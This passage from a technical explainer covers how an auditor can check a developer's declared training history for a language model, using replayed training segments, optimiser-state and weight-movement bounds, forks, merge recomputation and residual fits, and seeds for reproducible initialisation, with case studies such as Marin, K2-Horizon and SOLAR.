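With this log, the auditor can test the updates and the answers separately. To test the updates, the auditor trains on the logged answers and compares the weights, as with fine-tuning. This doesn't show that the model wrote the answers, since the developer could have taken them from a stronger model. To test that, the auditor can load the checkpoint named in the log, run some of the answers through it, and check that the logged seeds lead to the logged tokens in all but a few borderline cases. Old tool responses are harder to test, but if the developer committed to them at the time, the auditor can at least rule out later changes.

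The text takes up little space. If each step uses 1,000 answers of 10,000 tokens, and each token and its probability together take 8 bytes, 400 steps produce 32 GB. Saving the weights after every step would take 324 TB, so a developer would probably keep only some checkpoints and let the auditor regenerate the others by replay.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting tests with maths and programming tasks where a fixed rule gives the reward, because the auditor then doesn't have to examine a reward model's history. They also count direct preference optimisation (DPO) as reinforcement learning, but other researchers don't, so the auditor in the example should ask the developer whether its declaration covers DPO. In its usual form, DPO trains a model on fixed pairs of better and worse answers, so it is about as easy to replay as supervised fine-tuning.

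The auditor can test the declaration without any of these logs, because the developer claims that supervised fine-tuning alone led from P100 to A1. If the replayed weights differ from A1 by far more than the tolerance, the declared training didn't produce A1, but the mismatch doesn't reveal what did. The developer might have used reinforcement learning, other data or a different learning rate. If the developer then admits to 400 steps of reinforcement learning but kept no log of them, the auditor can't test the new account.

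## How missing checkpoints and unexplained forks show up

An auditor can replay a segment only if the record includes a checkpoint at each end and a description of what happened in between. Real records often lack some of this, and the auditor then has to judge from indirect evidence whether the missing part mattered.

### The traces of a gap

Suppose again that checkpoints P31 to P34 are missing from the example developer's graph. P30 belongs to step 60,000 and P35 to step 70,000. If the developer deleted the four records after writing the chain, P35's record still contains the digest of P34's record, but no record in the log has that digest, so the auditor knows that a record once existed. If the developer never wrote the four records, P35's record lists P30 as its parent and every digest matches. The only trace is that the step count increases by 10,000 from P30 to P35 and by 2,000 on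 every other edge.

The position in the training data provides a second way to check the step count. If every batch is the same size, the number of steps multiplied by the batch size should equal the number of examples used. The two can differ for harmless reasons, as happened when the open lab Marin trained a model with 32 billion weights. Its batches normally held 8,192 sequences of 4,096 tokens, but between steps 18,500 and 21,010 they held 7,680, because the team had only three groups of processors and needed a number divisible by three. An auditor who assumed a constant batch size would think about 5.3 billion tokens were missing.

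The optimiser state should also follow from the state before it. At each step, Adam multiplies v, the running average of squared gradients, by a constant b₂ and adds a term that can't be negative. So one step can't reduce v to less than b₂ times its previous value. PyTorch, the most common training software, sets b₂ to 0.999 by default, so after 100 steps every value of v is still at least 90% of what it was. If the auditor finds a value that has halved, at least 693 steps must have passed. Many developers of large language models use 0.95 instead, which allows v to halve in 14 steps and makes the check nearly useless. The check also fails wherever the developer started a stage with a fresh optimiser.

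### How far Adam can move a weight

The auditor can also check whether the weights moved further than the declared number of steps allows. Adam limits how far any weight can move in one step, however large the gradients are. To see why, write out its two running averages for a single weight, where g₀ is the latest gradient, g₁ the one before it, and so on:

m = (1 − b₁)(g₀ + b₁g₁ + b₁²g₂ + …)

v = (1 − b₂)(g₀² + b₂g₁² + b₂²g₂² + …)

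The weight moves by η · m / √v, where η is the learning rate, so the task is to show that m can't be large when v is small. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that for any two lists of numbers x and y,

(Σ xᵢyᵢ)² ≤ (Σ xᵢ²)(Σ yᵢ²)

Take xᵢ = (b₁/√b₂)ⁱ and yᵢ = (√b₂)ⁱgᵢ. Their products add up to the bracket in the formula for m. The squares of y add up to v / (1 − b₂). The squares of x form a geometric series whose sum is at most 1 / (1 − b₁²/b₂), provided that b₁² is smaller than b₂. Putting these together gives

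|m| / √v ≤ c, where c = (1 − b₁) / (√(1 − b₂) · √(1 − b₁²/b₂))

Each step therefore moves a weight by at most cη, and N steps at a constant learning rate move it by at most cηN. If the learning rate varies, the total limit is c times the sum of the learning rates over those steps. Adam's bias correction lowers the per-step limit at the start of training and never raises it above cη.

*Generalization error bounds for iterative learning algorithms with bounded updates* (2023) proves the same limit for a single step. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) also gives it, as a sharper version of a simpler bound. Using the limit to look for missing training steps is inferred from those proofs and is not an established audit method.

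The value of c is about 1.165 when b₁ = 0.9 and b₂ = 0.95, the settings Miahi and Belilovsky list for several well-known model families, including Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. If a record lists 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, no weight should have moved more than about 0.006. If one has moved by 0.02, the training must have taken more than 1,700 steps, or the record is wrong about the learning rate or the optimiser. The auditor needs to know b₂ because at PyTorch's default of 0.999, c rises to 7.27, and the same 500 steps allow a move of 0.036.

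Several complications can make an honest record fail:

- Weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, adds up to ηλ|w| per step for a weight w and decay setting λ. With λ = 0.1, this adds at most 0.0005 over the 500 steps for a weight of size 1, and far less for most weights.
- Rounding a checkpoint to bfloat16 can shift each stored value. For weights near 0.01, the two checkpoints together can be off by about 0.00006. For weights just above 1 they can be off by 0.008, which is more than the whole 500-step limit.
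- If the developer trains without a 32-bit master copy, rounding happens at every step and can double the size of a move.
- Other optimisers need their own limits. Plain gradient descent has none, because its steps grow with the gradient. Miahi and Belilovsky warn that their results may not carry over to Muon, a newer optimiser.

Passing the test proves very little. At a pretraining learning rate of 0.0003, each weight can move by up to 0.7 over the 2,000 steps of one segment and still pass. The median weight magnitude in the five models that Miahi and Belilovsky measured was between 0.010 and 0.018, so the developer could replace most of the weights with unrelated ones without failing the test.

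### Why size alone won't reveal reinforcement learning

The movement limit would probably not expose the 400 hidden steps of reinforcement learning between P100 and A1 either. Suppose the record for this edge lists 100 steps of fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00001, which gives a limit of about 0.0012. Miahi and Belilovsky put the usual learning rate for reinforcement learning at about a tenth of the fine-tuning rate in this example. At that rate, 400 steps can move a weight by at most another 0.0005, so a weight could exceed the limit only if both stages had pushed it steadily in the same direction. Most weights get pushed back and forth, and if the direction changed at random, the hidden steps would typically move a weight by about 0.00002.

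Several groups have measured how reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, and most found small changes. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged, counting values within 0.00001 of each other as equal. Even after more than 8,000 steps, 86% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights were unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

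A fixed tolerance suits bfloat16 poorly because the gaps between its values grow with their magnitude. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored value was identical before and after training. They still found a clear difference, with 36 to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6 to 19% after supervised fine-tuning.

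Much of this apparent lack of change comes from the number format. According to Miahi and Belilovsky, bfloat16 can't register a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.01, that is about 0.00004, which takes about 13 steps in the same direction at a learning rate of 0.000003. In their experiments, about 99% of the gradients at each step were not zero, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 weights did not change. The small updates accumulate in the 32-bit master copy until they are large enough to change the bfloat16 weights. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) likewise found that the effect was strong in bfloat16 and weak in 32-bit weights, and Zhu and colleagues removed most of it by raising the learning rate. An auditor who compares master copies will therefore see many more changed weights than one who has only the 16-bit files.

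Contrary to the general picture, *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that about 98% of the parameters changed in every version of Qwen3-14B it examined, and that the total change from reinforcement learning was comparable to that from one of two kinds of supervised fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues, however, found that 68% of weights were unchanged in a model trained with reinforcement learning from the same base. The two groups may have used different number formats or defined a change differently.

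Counting changed weights also doesn't measure how far they moved. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) measured the overall change relative to the original weights in two models. This change was about 0.0014 in both after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.0035 and 0.0094 after supervised fine-tuning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found a relative change of about 0.001 in the main layers of a model with 14 billion weights after 200 steps of reinforcement learning. No weight had moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of its tensor.

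In *Sparse but Critical*, reinforcement learning changed the weights by between a seventh and two fifths as much as supervised fine-tuning did. If the same proportions held between P100 and A1, a loose replay tolerance could hide the entire reinforcement learning stage. The loosest tolerance in the SciCheck experiments, 84% of the distance the weights moved, would be too loose. The auditor needs a tolerance well below a seventh of the change from supervised fine-tuning.

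The auditor can't treat a sparse change as a sign of reinforcement learning, because supervised fine-tuning with a low learning rate can produce the same pattern. Mukherjee and colleagues also saw this pattern when a model was fine-tuned on its own best answers. In the example, the later fine-tuning would change nearly every weight and hide any earlier sparse change.

Small changes to the weights can have a large effect on behaviour. Miahi and Belilovsky used reinforcement learning to train five models of up to 7 billion weights on maths problems, and the performance of all five stabilised within 400 steps.

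### Why training runs fork

A fork is easier to spot than an extra stage because two records list the same parent. Forks have long been very common in large-model training. Meta's 2022 report on OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, describes at least 35 manual restarts in two months because of hardware failures. When the training error grew out of control, the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate. Google's report on PaLM from the same year describes about 20 loss spikes, or sudden rises in the training error. The team returned to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches.

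Restarting a run from its latest checkpoint, as after a crash, doesn't create a fork because that checkpoint has no child yet, but restarting from an earlier one does. After a rewind like PaLM's, the data position also runs ahead of the step count, which would look like undeclared training to an auditor.

Marin's retrospective on its 32-billion-parameter model gives a much more detailed history. Training forked at two points, and the team abandoned three of the five branches.

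| Fork at step | Branch | What the team changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | "Necromancy" | Rebuilt the optimiser state | Abandoned within a few thousand steps |
| 80,000 | Muon | Replaced the optimiser | Abandoned |
| 80,000 | QK-Norm | Added a normalising step to the attention layers | Continued to step 160,000 |
| 160,000 | Bison | Lowered the learning rate and added selected data | Reached step 192,000, then abandoned |
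| 160,000 | Mantis | As Bison, with a new shuffle and cleaner maths data | Reached step 192,000 and became the released model |

Loss spikes appeared early in the run and grew persistent after about 70,000 steps. The team first limited the size of the gradients and updates and skipped steps that looked abnormal, but by step 80,000 the spikes were unavoidable. Rebuilding the optimiser state helped for only a few thousand steps, and with Muon the error eventually rose. Only the change to the attention layers stopped the spikes for good. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) gives a shorter account of the same failed fixes. It adds that interruptions were routine early in training because the cloud provider could reclaim the machines at any time.

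The team abandoned Bison for different reasons. Its maths data turned out to include test questions from GSM8K, a standard maths benchmark. The training copies used a different format from the usual benchmark prompt, so the model did worse with that prompt. Then, near step 190,000, the training loss shifted permanently, while the loss on held-out data stayed steady. Such a shift normally means the training data has changed, but the mix was the same. The team traced the shift to a weak shuffling method that put similar examples close together, then went back to step 160,000 and trained Mantis with a better shuffle.

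If Marin had kept a poor lineage record, an auditor would have found nearly every trace described above, including optimiser states that didn't follow from their predecessors, a change of optimiser, a training loss that suggested undeclared data, and two different checkpoints for step 192,000. Both final branches also carry the experiment number 1529, which would have made them hard to tell apart by name. The released model's ancestors account for about 6.44 trillion tokens of training, and the abandoned branches used another 1.1 trillion. An auditor who compared the declared training with the electricity bill would therefore have found about a sixth more computing than the final model needed.

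Marin documented all of this, so none of it was suspicious. Its model card on Hugging Face lists the abandoned "necromancy" restart among the training phases.

### Forks that developers plan

Other forks are part of the training plan. Developers often finish pretraining with an annealing phase, in which the learning rate falls towards zero, and may try several versions from the same checkpoint. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes two such branches for a Turkish language model, one trained on sequences of up to 8,192 tokens and the other on sequences of up to 1,024. The developers also averaged the first branch with the main run. The average did best on a small internal test, but this advantage didn't carry over to practical tasks, and they chose the branch with shorter sequences. The final model doesn't descend from the longer-sequence branch or the average.

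Research on training produces even more branches. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) pretrained a small model, forked it at several intermediate checkpoints, and put each branch through annealing, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. An auditor who saw only one of those branches and the main run might think somebody had secretly applied reinforcement learning to a half-trained model. Hyperparameter sweeps, in which a developer tries several settings from the same starting point, look similar, as do repeated runs that differ only in their random seed. Miahi and Belilovsky used four seeds for each model, so each starting checkpoint has at least four children.

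The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents planned forks at a much larger scale. MBZUAI (2026), the Abu Dhabi university whose researchers built the six K2-Horizon models, launched them in September 2026. The team released 380 checkpoints and the logs of 58 training runs. It forked the largest model, which has about 375 billion weights, into five copies after the last stage before post-training. The team trained the copies in parallel with reinforcement learning, each for a different domain such as search or scientific reasoning, and then merged them into one model.

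The smaller K2-Horizon models have more irregular histories. For the versions with 3.7 and 7 billion weights, the team started reinforcement learning on programming from a checkpoint already trained on maths, because this worked better than starting from the earlier checkpoint. That comparison probably left an abandoned branch. For the 0.9-billion version, starting reinforcement learning on maths from a late checkpoint made the model's answers lose their variety, so the team alternated between maths and programming.

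Even this unusually open project has a small gap in its record of reinforcement learning. The published timeline gives no duration for the first maths stage of the 0.9-billion-parameter model; the stated reason is that the stage was "delivered as a checkpoint". If a less open developer left out the duration of a reinforcement learning stage, an auditor might well suspect concealment.

The closest published parallel to the running example is *Indic-Task Gains and Regressions after Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It describes two reinforcement learning runs that started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, one for general tasks and one for tasks in Indian languages. The general model was released, and the other was kept for research. The paper also states that the unreleased run did not continue from the released model. Without that statement, an outsider with only the release could not know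 that the checkpoint had a second child.

### What would settle each anomaly

These cases suggest that an auditor should ask for a specific record before deciding what an anomaly means.

| Anomaly | Innocent causes | Suspicious reading | Record that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parent digest matches no record | Lost file; failed export from the tracker | The developer removed an undeclared stage | An anchored copy of the log from before the loss |
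| The step count jumps | Deleted checkpoints; longer saving interval | Other training took place in between | Full state on both sides of the gap, for a replay across it |
| The data position doesn't match the steps | New batch size; batches skipped after a spike | Undeclared steps or data | Anchored settings for each run and the data loader's log |
| The optimiser state doesn't fit | New stage; new optimiser; rebuilt state | The run started from another checkpoint | Digest of the state that the program loaded |
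| A weight moved too far | Wrong learning rate in the record; rounding | More steps than declared | Anchored settings, then a replay |
| The training loss shifts suddenly | Poor shuffling | Undeclared data | Digest of the training examples in order |
| A branch has no recorded end | Crash; sweep; abandoned experiment | The released model came from this branch | Replay of the declared branch and the branch's job records |

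Most of these records need supporting evidence from before the audit. For example, a developer's note about skipping 300 batches after a loss spike in March is much more convincing if a regulator received the digest of the changed settings at the time.

### A branch with no recorded end

Suppose the auditor finds a fork in the example's programming branch. A4 has the declared child A5, but the log also contains a record for another child, X1. A run labelled "trial" started on 20 March and saved X1 after 50 steps. The log has no later checkpoint or end time for that run.

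An engineer may have tried a different learning rate, disliked the result and stopped the job, which would be harmless. More worryingly, the developer may have continued from X1 with reinforcement learning, saved the result as A5, and falsely named A4 as its parent. Marin abandoned three of its five branches, and a large training project with no abandoned branches would be more surprising, so the missing end alone should hardly raise the auditor's suspicion.

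The auditor should start with the settings behind X1's code digest. If they specify supervised fine-tuning at twice A5's learning rate, they fit the harmless explanation, though they only cover the first 50 steps. Next, the auditor can replay the declared 100 steps from A4 to A5. If the result matches A5 within a tight tolerance, A5's weights came from the declared training, and the developer did not need X1 to produce them. Replaying A5 to A6 and recomputing M and R can then rule out the other routes by which this branch's weights could have reached the release after A4.

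The auditor may also want to know what happened to the trial. If each fine-tuning step takes 30 seconds, the first 50 steps would have taken 25 minutes. If the job released its processors after 40 minutes, it had time for at most 80 fine-tuning steps, and certainly not for 400 steps of reinforcement learning, which are slower because the model has to write its own answers. If the job kept the processors for three days, the developer would have to explain what it ran in the remaining time. A bill from an outside cloud provider would be better evidence of how long the job kept its processors than the developer's own job log.

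If the trial did continue with reinforcement learning, the declaration about R could still be true, because the trial's weights would not be among R's ancestors. The auditor should then ask whether the developer later trained A5 or A6 on any answers that the trial model wrote.

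## How merged weights and re-initialised layers show up

Weights from an abandoned branch can still end up in the released model through a merge. The example developer declares that M is the average of A6 and B6. Suppose it also trained a third branch from P100 with reinforcement learning, saved the result as C, and mixed some of C into M. Every replay along the two declared branches would succeed, but the declaration that R involved no reinforcement learning would be false.

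### Averages, task vectors and TIES

The simplest merge is a weighted average,

W = Σ aᵢWᵢ

where Wᵢ stands for the weights of parent i and the coefficients aᵢ add up to 1. For M both coefficients are 0.5, so a weight of 0.30 in A6 and 0.34 in B6 becomes 0.32. The parents can also be checkpoints from a single run. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed team, compared equal coefficients with ones that favour later checkpoints. The choice mattered less and less as training went on.

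Task-vector merging adds up changes instead. A task vector, τᵢ = Wᵢ − W₀, is the change that fine-tuning made to a common ancestor W₀, and the merge is

W = W₀ + Σ λᵢτᵢ

where λᵢ sets the strength of each change. Writing out the task vectors gives (1 − Σλᵢ)W₀ + ΣλᵢWᵢ, which is again a weighted average, but with the ancestor as an extra parent. If the developer added the full changes from both branches to P100, the result would be A6 + B6 − P100, and the record would have to list P100 as a parent with a coefficient of −1.

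Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, argue that such sums lose information, because small, unimportant changes dilute large ones and changes in opposite directions cancel out. Their method, TIES, has three steps:

1. Keep only the largest changes in each branch, for example the top 20%, and set the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and note whether the total is positive or negative.
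3. Average only the changes with that sign, and add the result to the ancestor, scaled if necessary.

Suppose three branches changed a weight by +0.05, −0.02 and +0.01, and the first step of TIES removes the +0.01. The other two changes add up to +0.03, so TIES keeps only the positive one and moves the weight by 0.05. A plain average of all three changes would move it by about 0.013. TIES is non-linear because no fixed set of coefficients describes what it does to every weight.

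### Merges in released models

Merging is now an ordinary step in building a model. SK Telecom's A.X K2 has 688 billion weights. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the released base model is a weighted average of the last six pretraining checkpoints, saved 25 steps apart, so no training step produced its weights. If the example developer had ended pretraining this way, five of the six parent checkpoints would fall between P99 and P100, where its record has none.

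*Command A* (2025) describes a much denser graph for a model from the Canadian company Cohere. Separate teams fine-tuned experts in areas such as code, safety and mathematics, and Cohere merged them into one model. It trained a second set of experts from that model, merged those too, and finished with more fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Some experts were themselves merges of runs that differed only in their random seed. After training the code expert with reinforcement learning, Cohere merged it with the checkpoint from which that training had started, so that checkpoint is both a parent and a grandparent of the result.

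Some merges combine models trained with reinforcement learning. *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025) describes training separate experts with reinforcement learning, merging them and then applying more reinforcement learning. The K2 Team similarly merged its five reinforcement learning branches. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes an e-commerce model whose developers lacked the resources for full training in long step-by-step reasoning, so they merged in a general model that already had this ability. An auditor who looked only at the e-commerce branch would find no training that explained the merged model's reasoning ability.

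Merging is popular because it takes little compute and often improves the model. In ByteDance's tests, averaging checkpoints raised a 100-billion-parameter model's score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, from 54.3 to 61.6. ByteDance's paper also notes that the reports on DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 mention merging but give few details. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that an average of 13 late checkpoints ranked best overall, but the developers kept a single checkpoint as their base model because the gains came with trade-offs. A chain with one parent per checkpoint could describe that base model, but it would misdescribe the merged models.

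### Recomputing a merge

A merge is the easiest edge in the graph to verify because it takes one pass through the parents' files, with no gradients and usually no random numbers. *LLMTailor* (2026) explains that MergeKit, a widely used merging tool, works from a short text file that lists the source models, the method and the layers to use. An auditor who has the parents, this file, the tool version and the numerical precision can rerun the merge and compare digests.

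Precision matters because rounding can change the merged weights. For two parents with coefficients of 0.5, halving is exact and only the addition needs rounding, so most programs will produce the same weights. With three parents, the order of the additions and the format of the intermediate results can change the last digit. Reproducing a DARE merge also requires the random seed, because DARE drops a random share of the weight changes and enlarges the rest to compensate.

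The auditor can also spot-check a weighted average. Each weight in M depends only on the weights at the same position in A6 and B6, so the auditor can recompute a single 64 MB slice of M from the matching slices of A6 and B6, and use Merkle proofs to check that all three slices belong to the committed checkpoints. For TIES, the auditor also needs the cut-off from the first step, which depends on all the changes in a branch.

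A match proves only that the arithmetic is right. A developer that took M from somewhere else could compute 2M − B6 and call the result A6, and the merge would still match. Replaying the segment from A5 to A6 would expose this, because the declared training would not produce those weights.

A merge involves no training steps, so M's step count needs a definition. If each fine-tuning branch has 600 steps, M is 200,600 steps from P0 along either branch, but its ancestry contains 201,200 steps in total. The simplest solution is to record the steps on each edge and let the auditor add them up. MergeKit leaves out the optimiser state, so any training after the merge normally starts with a fresh one.

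When an adapter is merged into a base model, the record should list both as inputs, each with its own edge. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model that ended training as a quantised base plus a separate adapter. Its developers merged the two and converted the result to bfloat16, and they recommend treating this as an explicit, verified release step.

### Finding an undeclared parent

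If the recomputed merge doesn't match M, a least-squares fit can help explain why. The auditor finds the coefficients that bring a mixture of the declared parents closest to M, then examines the residual, the difference that remains.

Suppose A6, B6 and C each lie at a distance of 1 from P100, in directions a, b and c at right angles to one another. The right angles are realistic, since Bin Adil and Aamir describe the changes from different fine-tuning runs as nearly orthogonal. The developer merges the three branches with coefficients 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 but declares only A6 and B6. M's displacement from P100 is then

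0.5a + 0.3b + 0.2c

and its length is √(0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = √0.38, or about 0.62. When the auditor fits M to A6, B6 and P100, the best coefficients are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The residual is 0.2c, which has a length of 0.2, or about 32% of the total displacement. The auditor should include P100 in the fit even if the developer doesn't list it as a parent. Without it, the best coefficients for A6 and B6 are 0.6 and 0.4, and the residual rises to 40% for reasons that have nothing to do with C.

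The residual also points in the same direction as C's change from P100. If the log contains an abandoned branch, the auditor can compare that branch's change with the residual. A close match would identify the missing parent.

A real reinforcement learning branch would probably leave a smaller residual. With the proportions measured in *Sparse but Critical*, it would be only 5 to 14% of the total.

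Rounding can produce a residual of that size even if the developer declared every parent. Storing M in bfloat16 adds errors of roughly 0.15% of the overall size of the weights, while the fine-tuning changes in *Sparse but Critical* were only 0.35% and 0.94%. For a merge like this one, rounding alone could leave a residual of between a quarter and a little over half of the displacement. The auditor can distinguish rounding from an undeclared parent by recomputing the merge with the fitted coefficients, rounding it to bfloat16 and counting exact matches. If the parents and coefficients are right, nearly every weight should match.

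### When the fit misleads

Bin Adil and Aamir's modelDNA runs this kind of fit on samples of the weights. It measures how much closer the mixture comes to the model than the best single candidate. An exact merge scores close to 1, and an ordinary fine-tune with an irrelevant second candidate scores about 0.25, so the tool reports a merge only at 0.30 or above. In the worked case, A6, B6 and P100 would score about 0.68. The tool would correctly report a merge, but the auditor would be wrong to conclude that the list of parents was complete.

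The tests of modelDNA included two merges whose creators had published the recipe. For Monarch-7B, the published coefficients were 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the fit gave 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. Even so, the tool did not classify it as a merge, because the score was only 0.219. Monarch-7B's creator had combined DARE and TIES, and two of the parents were very similar. The close match between coefficients is encouraging evidence that the fit can recover them, but it comes from very few models, and nobody was trying to hide a parent.

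Several common situations make the residual hard to interpret:

- **Non-linear merges.** If DARE keeps 60% of the changes, the random gaps leave a residual of about 63% in the worked case even when the developer has declared all three parents. That is twice the residual from hiding C in a plain average.
- **Training after the merge.** A short fine-tuning stage that moved M by 0.2 in a new direction would leave a residual of the same size as the one from C. The auditor should therefore fit M itself, which requires the developer to have kept it.
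- **Parents that are nearly alike.** The changes in two of Monarch-7B's parents had a correlation of 0.987. If C's change resembled A6's that closely, a slightly larger coefficient for A6 would account for most of it, and the residual would fall from 32% to about 4%.
- **Quantisation.** In one of Bin Adil and Aamir's tests, a 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original, which corresponds to an error of about 6% of the weights' size. That is several times larger than a typical fine-tuning change, so the residual from R alone would say little.

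If a developer averages A6 and B6 and then averages the result with C, the final weights are the same, apart from rounding, as if all three had been merged at once with coefficients of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Only the record can show whether the intermediate checkpoint existed.

### New layers, copied layers and removed ones

The fit also requires models of the same shape. modelDNA reports no match between SOLAR 10.7B and its parent, Mistral 7B, because SOLAR has 48 layers and Mistral has 32. According to *SOLAR 10.7B* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023), the Korean company Upstage took two copies of Mistral 7B, removed the last 8 layers from one and the first 8 from the other, and stacked the rest. This method, called depth up-scaling, used layers 9 to 24 twice and the other 16 once.

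Before further training, every layer of the stack was an exact copy of a Mistral 7B layer, so hashing the contents of the 48 layers without their names would give only 32 different digests. The stacked model performed worse than Mistral 7B at first but recovered quickly once Upstage continued pretraining, which also made the duplicate layers diverge. Upstage made the released chat version by averaging two fine-tuned candidates. The European Open Source AI Index's *Solar* (2026) correctly lists Mistral-7B-v0.1 as the base model but leaves out the stacking and the merge. It also notes that Mistral has disclosed nothing about its training data, so Upstage could record the digest of Mistral's release but not the process that produced it.

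Developers can rebuild a model in several other ways that involve no training steps, but many programs restart the step counter at 0 afterwards. The record should therefore keep a cumulative step count alongside the program's own.

| Change | Weights that keep their ancestry | Effect on the loss | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser reset | All | Little, or a brief disturbance | A marker for the fresh optimiser; the new learning-rate schedule |
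| New output layer | All except that layer | Jumps to roughly the level of random guessing | Seed and code for the new layer |
| Larger vocabulary | All rows for the old tokens | Usually a small rise where new tokens appear | Map from old rows to new; seed for the added rows |
| Depth up-scaling | All, some of them twice | Jumps, then recovers quickly | Source of each new layer |
| Dense model to mixture of experts | All except the new router | Anything from no change to a jump | Source of each expert; seed for the router |
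| Pruning | Those that remain | Rises with the amount removed | Pruning rule, any sample text it used, and what it removed |

The jump in loss after replacing an output layer is easy to predict. A model that guesses evenly among V tokens has a loss of ln V, which is about 12.0 for A.X K2's vocabulary of 163,840 tokens. However, a shared vocabulary is only weak evidence that one model's weights came from another's. A.X K2 inherited its vocabulary unchanged from A.X K1, but SK Telecom says it trained the new model's weights from scratch.

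A developer usually turns a dense model into a mixture of experts by copying each feed-forward block several times and adding a router to choose among the copies for each token. If the copies are identical and the router's weights for the chosen ones add up to 1, the output doesn't change. The copies differ only after more training, so an auditor can best confirm their source from a checkpoint saved right after the conversion.

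Some methods leave much clearer traces in the per-tensor digests. *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (2025) describes LLaMA Pro, which inserts copied layers with some weights set to zero and then trains only those layers, so the original layers keep their digests. SK Telecom added an indexer, a component that selects which earlier tokens the model attends to, to A.X K2 and first trained only the indexer. During most of post-training, it froze the indexer and trained the rest of the model. An auditor could confirm both periods by checking which tensors changed, without replaying any training.

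How new layers are initialised also affects the loss. *Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker* (2025) enlarged a Mistral model and compared duplicating its middle layers with averaging or pooling existing ones. Duplication gave the lowest initial loss, while widening the layers made early training very unstable. A large jump in the loss may therefore mean only that the developer chose a method that disrupts the model more.

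A restarted learning rate is also weak evidence of a hidden run. SK Telecom restarted A.X K2's learning rate from zero for each of two later pretraining stages that extended the model's context length.

### A root that an auditor can recompute

A developer's claim to have trained a model from scratch means that the model's graph begins with random weights and takes none from an earlier model. Jia and colleagues' proposed check tests only whether the initial weights fit the right statistical distribution. The developer can provide much better evidence by committing to the random seed and the initialisation code before training. The auditor then runs the code and compares the digest of the result with the digest of P0. This also saves storage, because a few kilobytes of code and settings can replace an 810 GB file.

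The seed alone may not be enough to reproduce P0. *Match One, Learn with Graph* (2026), an object-detection paper, describes a common arrangement in which process number r uses the seed s + r, where s is the main seed. If each process creates its own part of the model, the initial weights depend on the number of processes. To make P0 reproducible, the developer could derive a separate seed for each tensor by hashing the main seed with the tensor's name, and generate the numbers on a CPU with a fully specified algorithm.

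A dishonest developer might also choose supposedly random initial weights that are close to a stolen model's. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) proposes preventing this by computing the random seed from the training dataset. The same seed sets the order of the data, so changing one bit of one example gives a completely different order. The paper argues that finding initial weights that lead to a particular set of final weights under this scheme may be computationally infeasible, but does not prove it.

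A genuine P0 is useful only if training continued from it. A thief could commit to a properly random P0 and then present stolen weights as P1, and the movement limit for Adam is too loose to rule this out. The auditor should therefore always replay the segment from P0 to P1. Running P1 on ordinary text is also worthwhile, because after 1% of pretraining it should perform far worse than P100, and a stolen finished model would not.

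The auditor can't just train from P0 to P100 and compare the results, because Jia and colleagues found that small differences accumulate and make a whole run impossible to reproduce. Each replay has to start from a committed checkpoint and cover a segment short enough to keep the error far below the distance between two independently trained models. For segments it doesn't replay, the auditor can measure how far the weights moved. If the developer swapped in an unrelated model late in pretraining, the weights would move much further in one segment than in its neighbours.

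Public checkpoints allow outsiders to rerun part of a model's pretraining. The research institute AI2 released a checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B from before the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining, including its optimiser state. It also released runs of that last stage under three seeds. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) restarted training from this checkpoint and reconstructed the data order of one official run, replacing only selected passages with test documents. An auditor could repeat this without the replacements to test whether the declared stage produces AI2's released weights.

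## Inferring ancestry from the weights when the record is missing or disputed

Unlike AI2, most developers release only a model's final weights, without the checkpoints and data needed for a rerun, so other people mostly rely on what the developer states. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) reports that only 27.9% of the people who publish models on Hugging Face, and 31.4% of those who use them in software projects, had been able to trace the lineage of models they wanted to reuse. They judged base models by metadata and reputation, without inspecting the weights.

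Anyone who doubts a stated lineage can compare the weights of the two models. This can give very strong evidence, but only with a baseline showing how similar unrelated models are. In January 2026, a comparison without a baseline led to a public accusation of copying in South Korea.

### The accusation against Upstage

Upstage, the company behind SOLAR 10.7B, was one of five teams that South Korea's science ministry had chosen to build national AI models, which they had to train from scratch. On 1 January Ko Suk-hyun, the head of the start-up Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage had derived its new model, Solar Open 100B, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5-Air. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, his main evidence was that some of the two models' LayerNorm weights were 96.8% similar. LayerNorm rescales the numbers passing between a model's layers,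 using one weight for each number.

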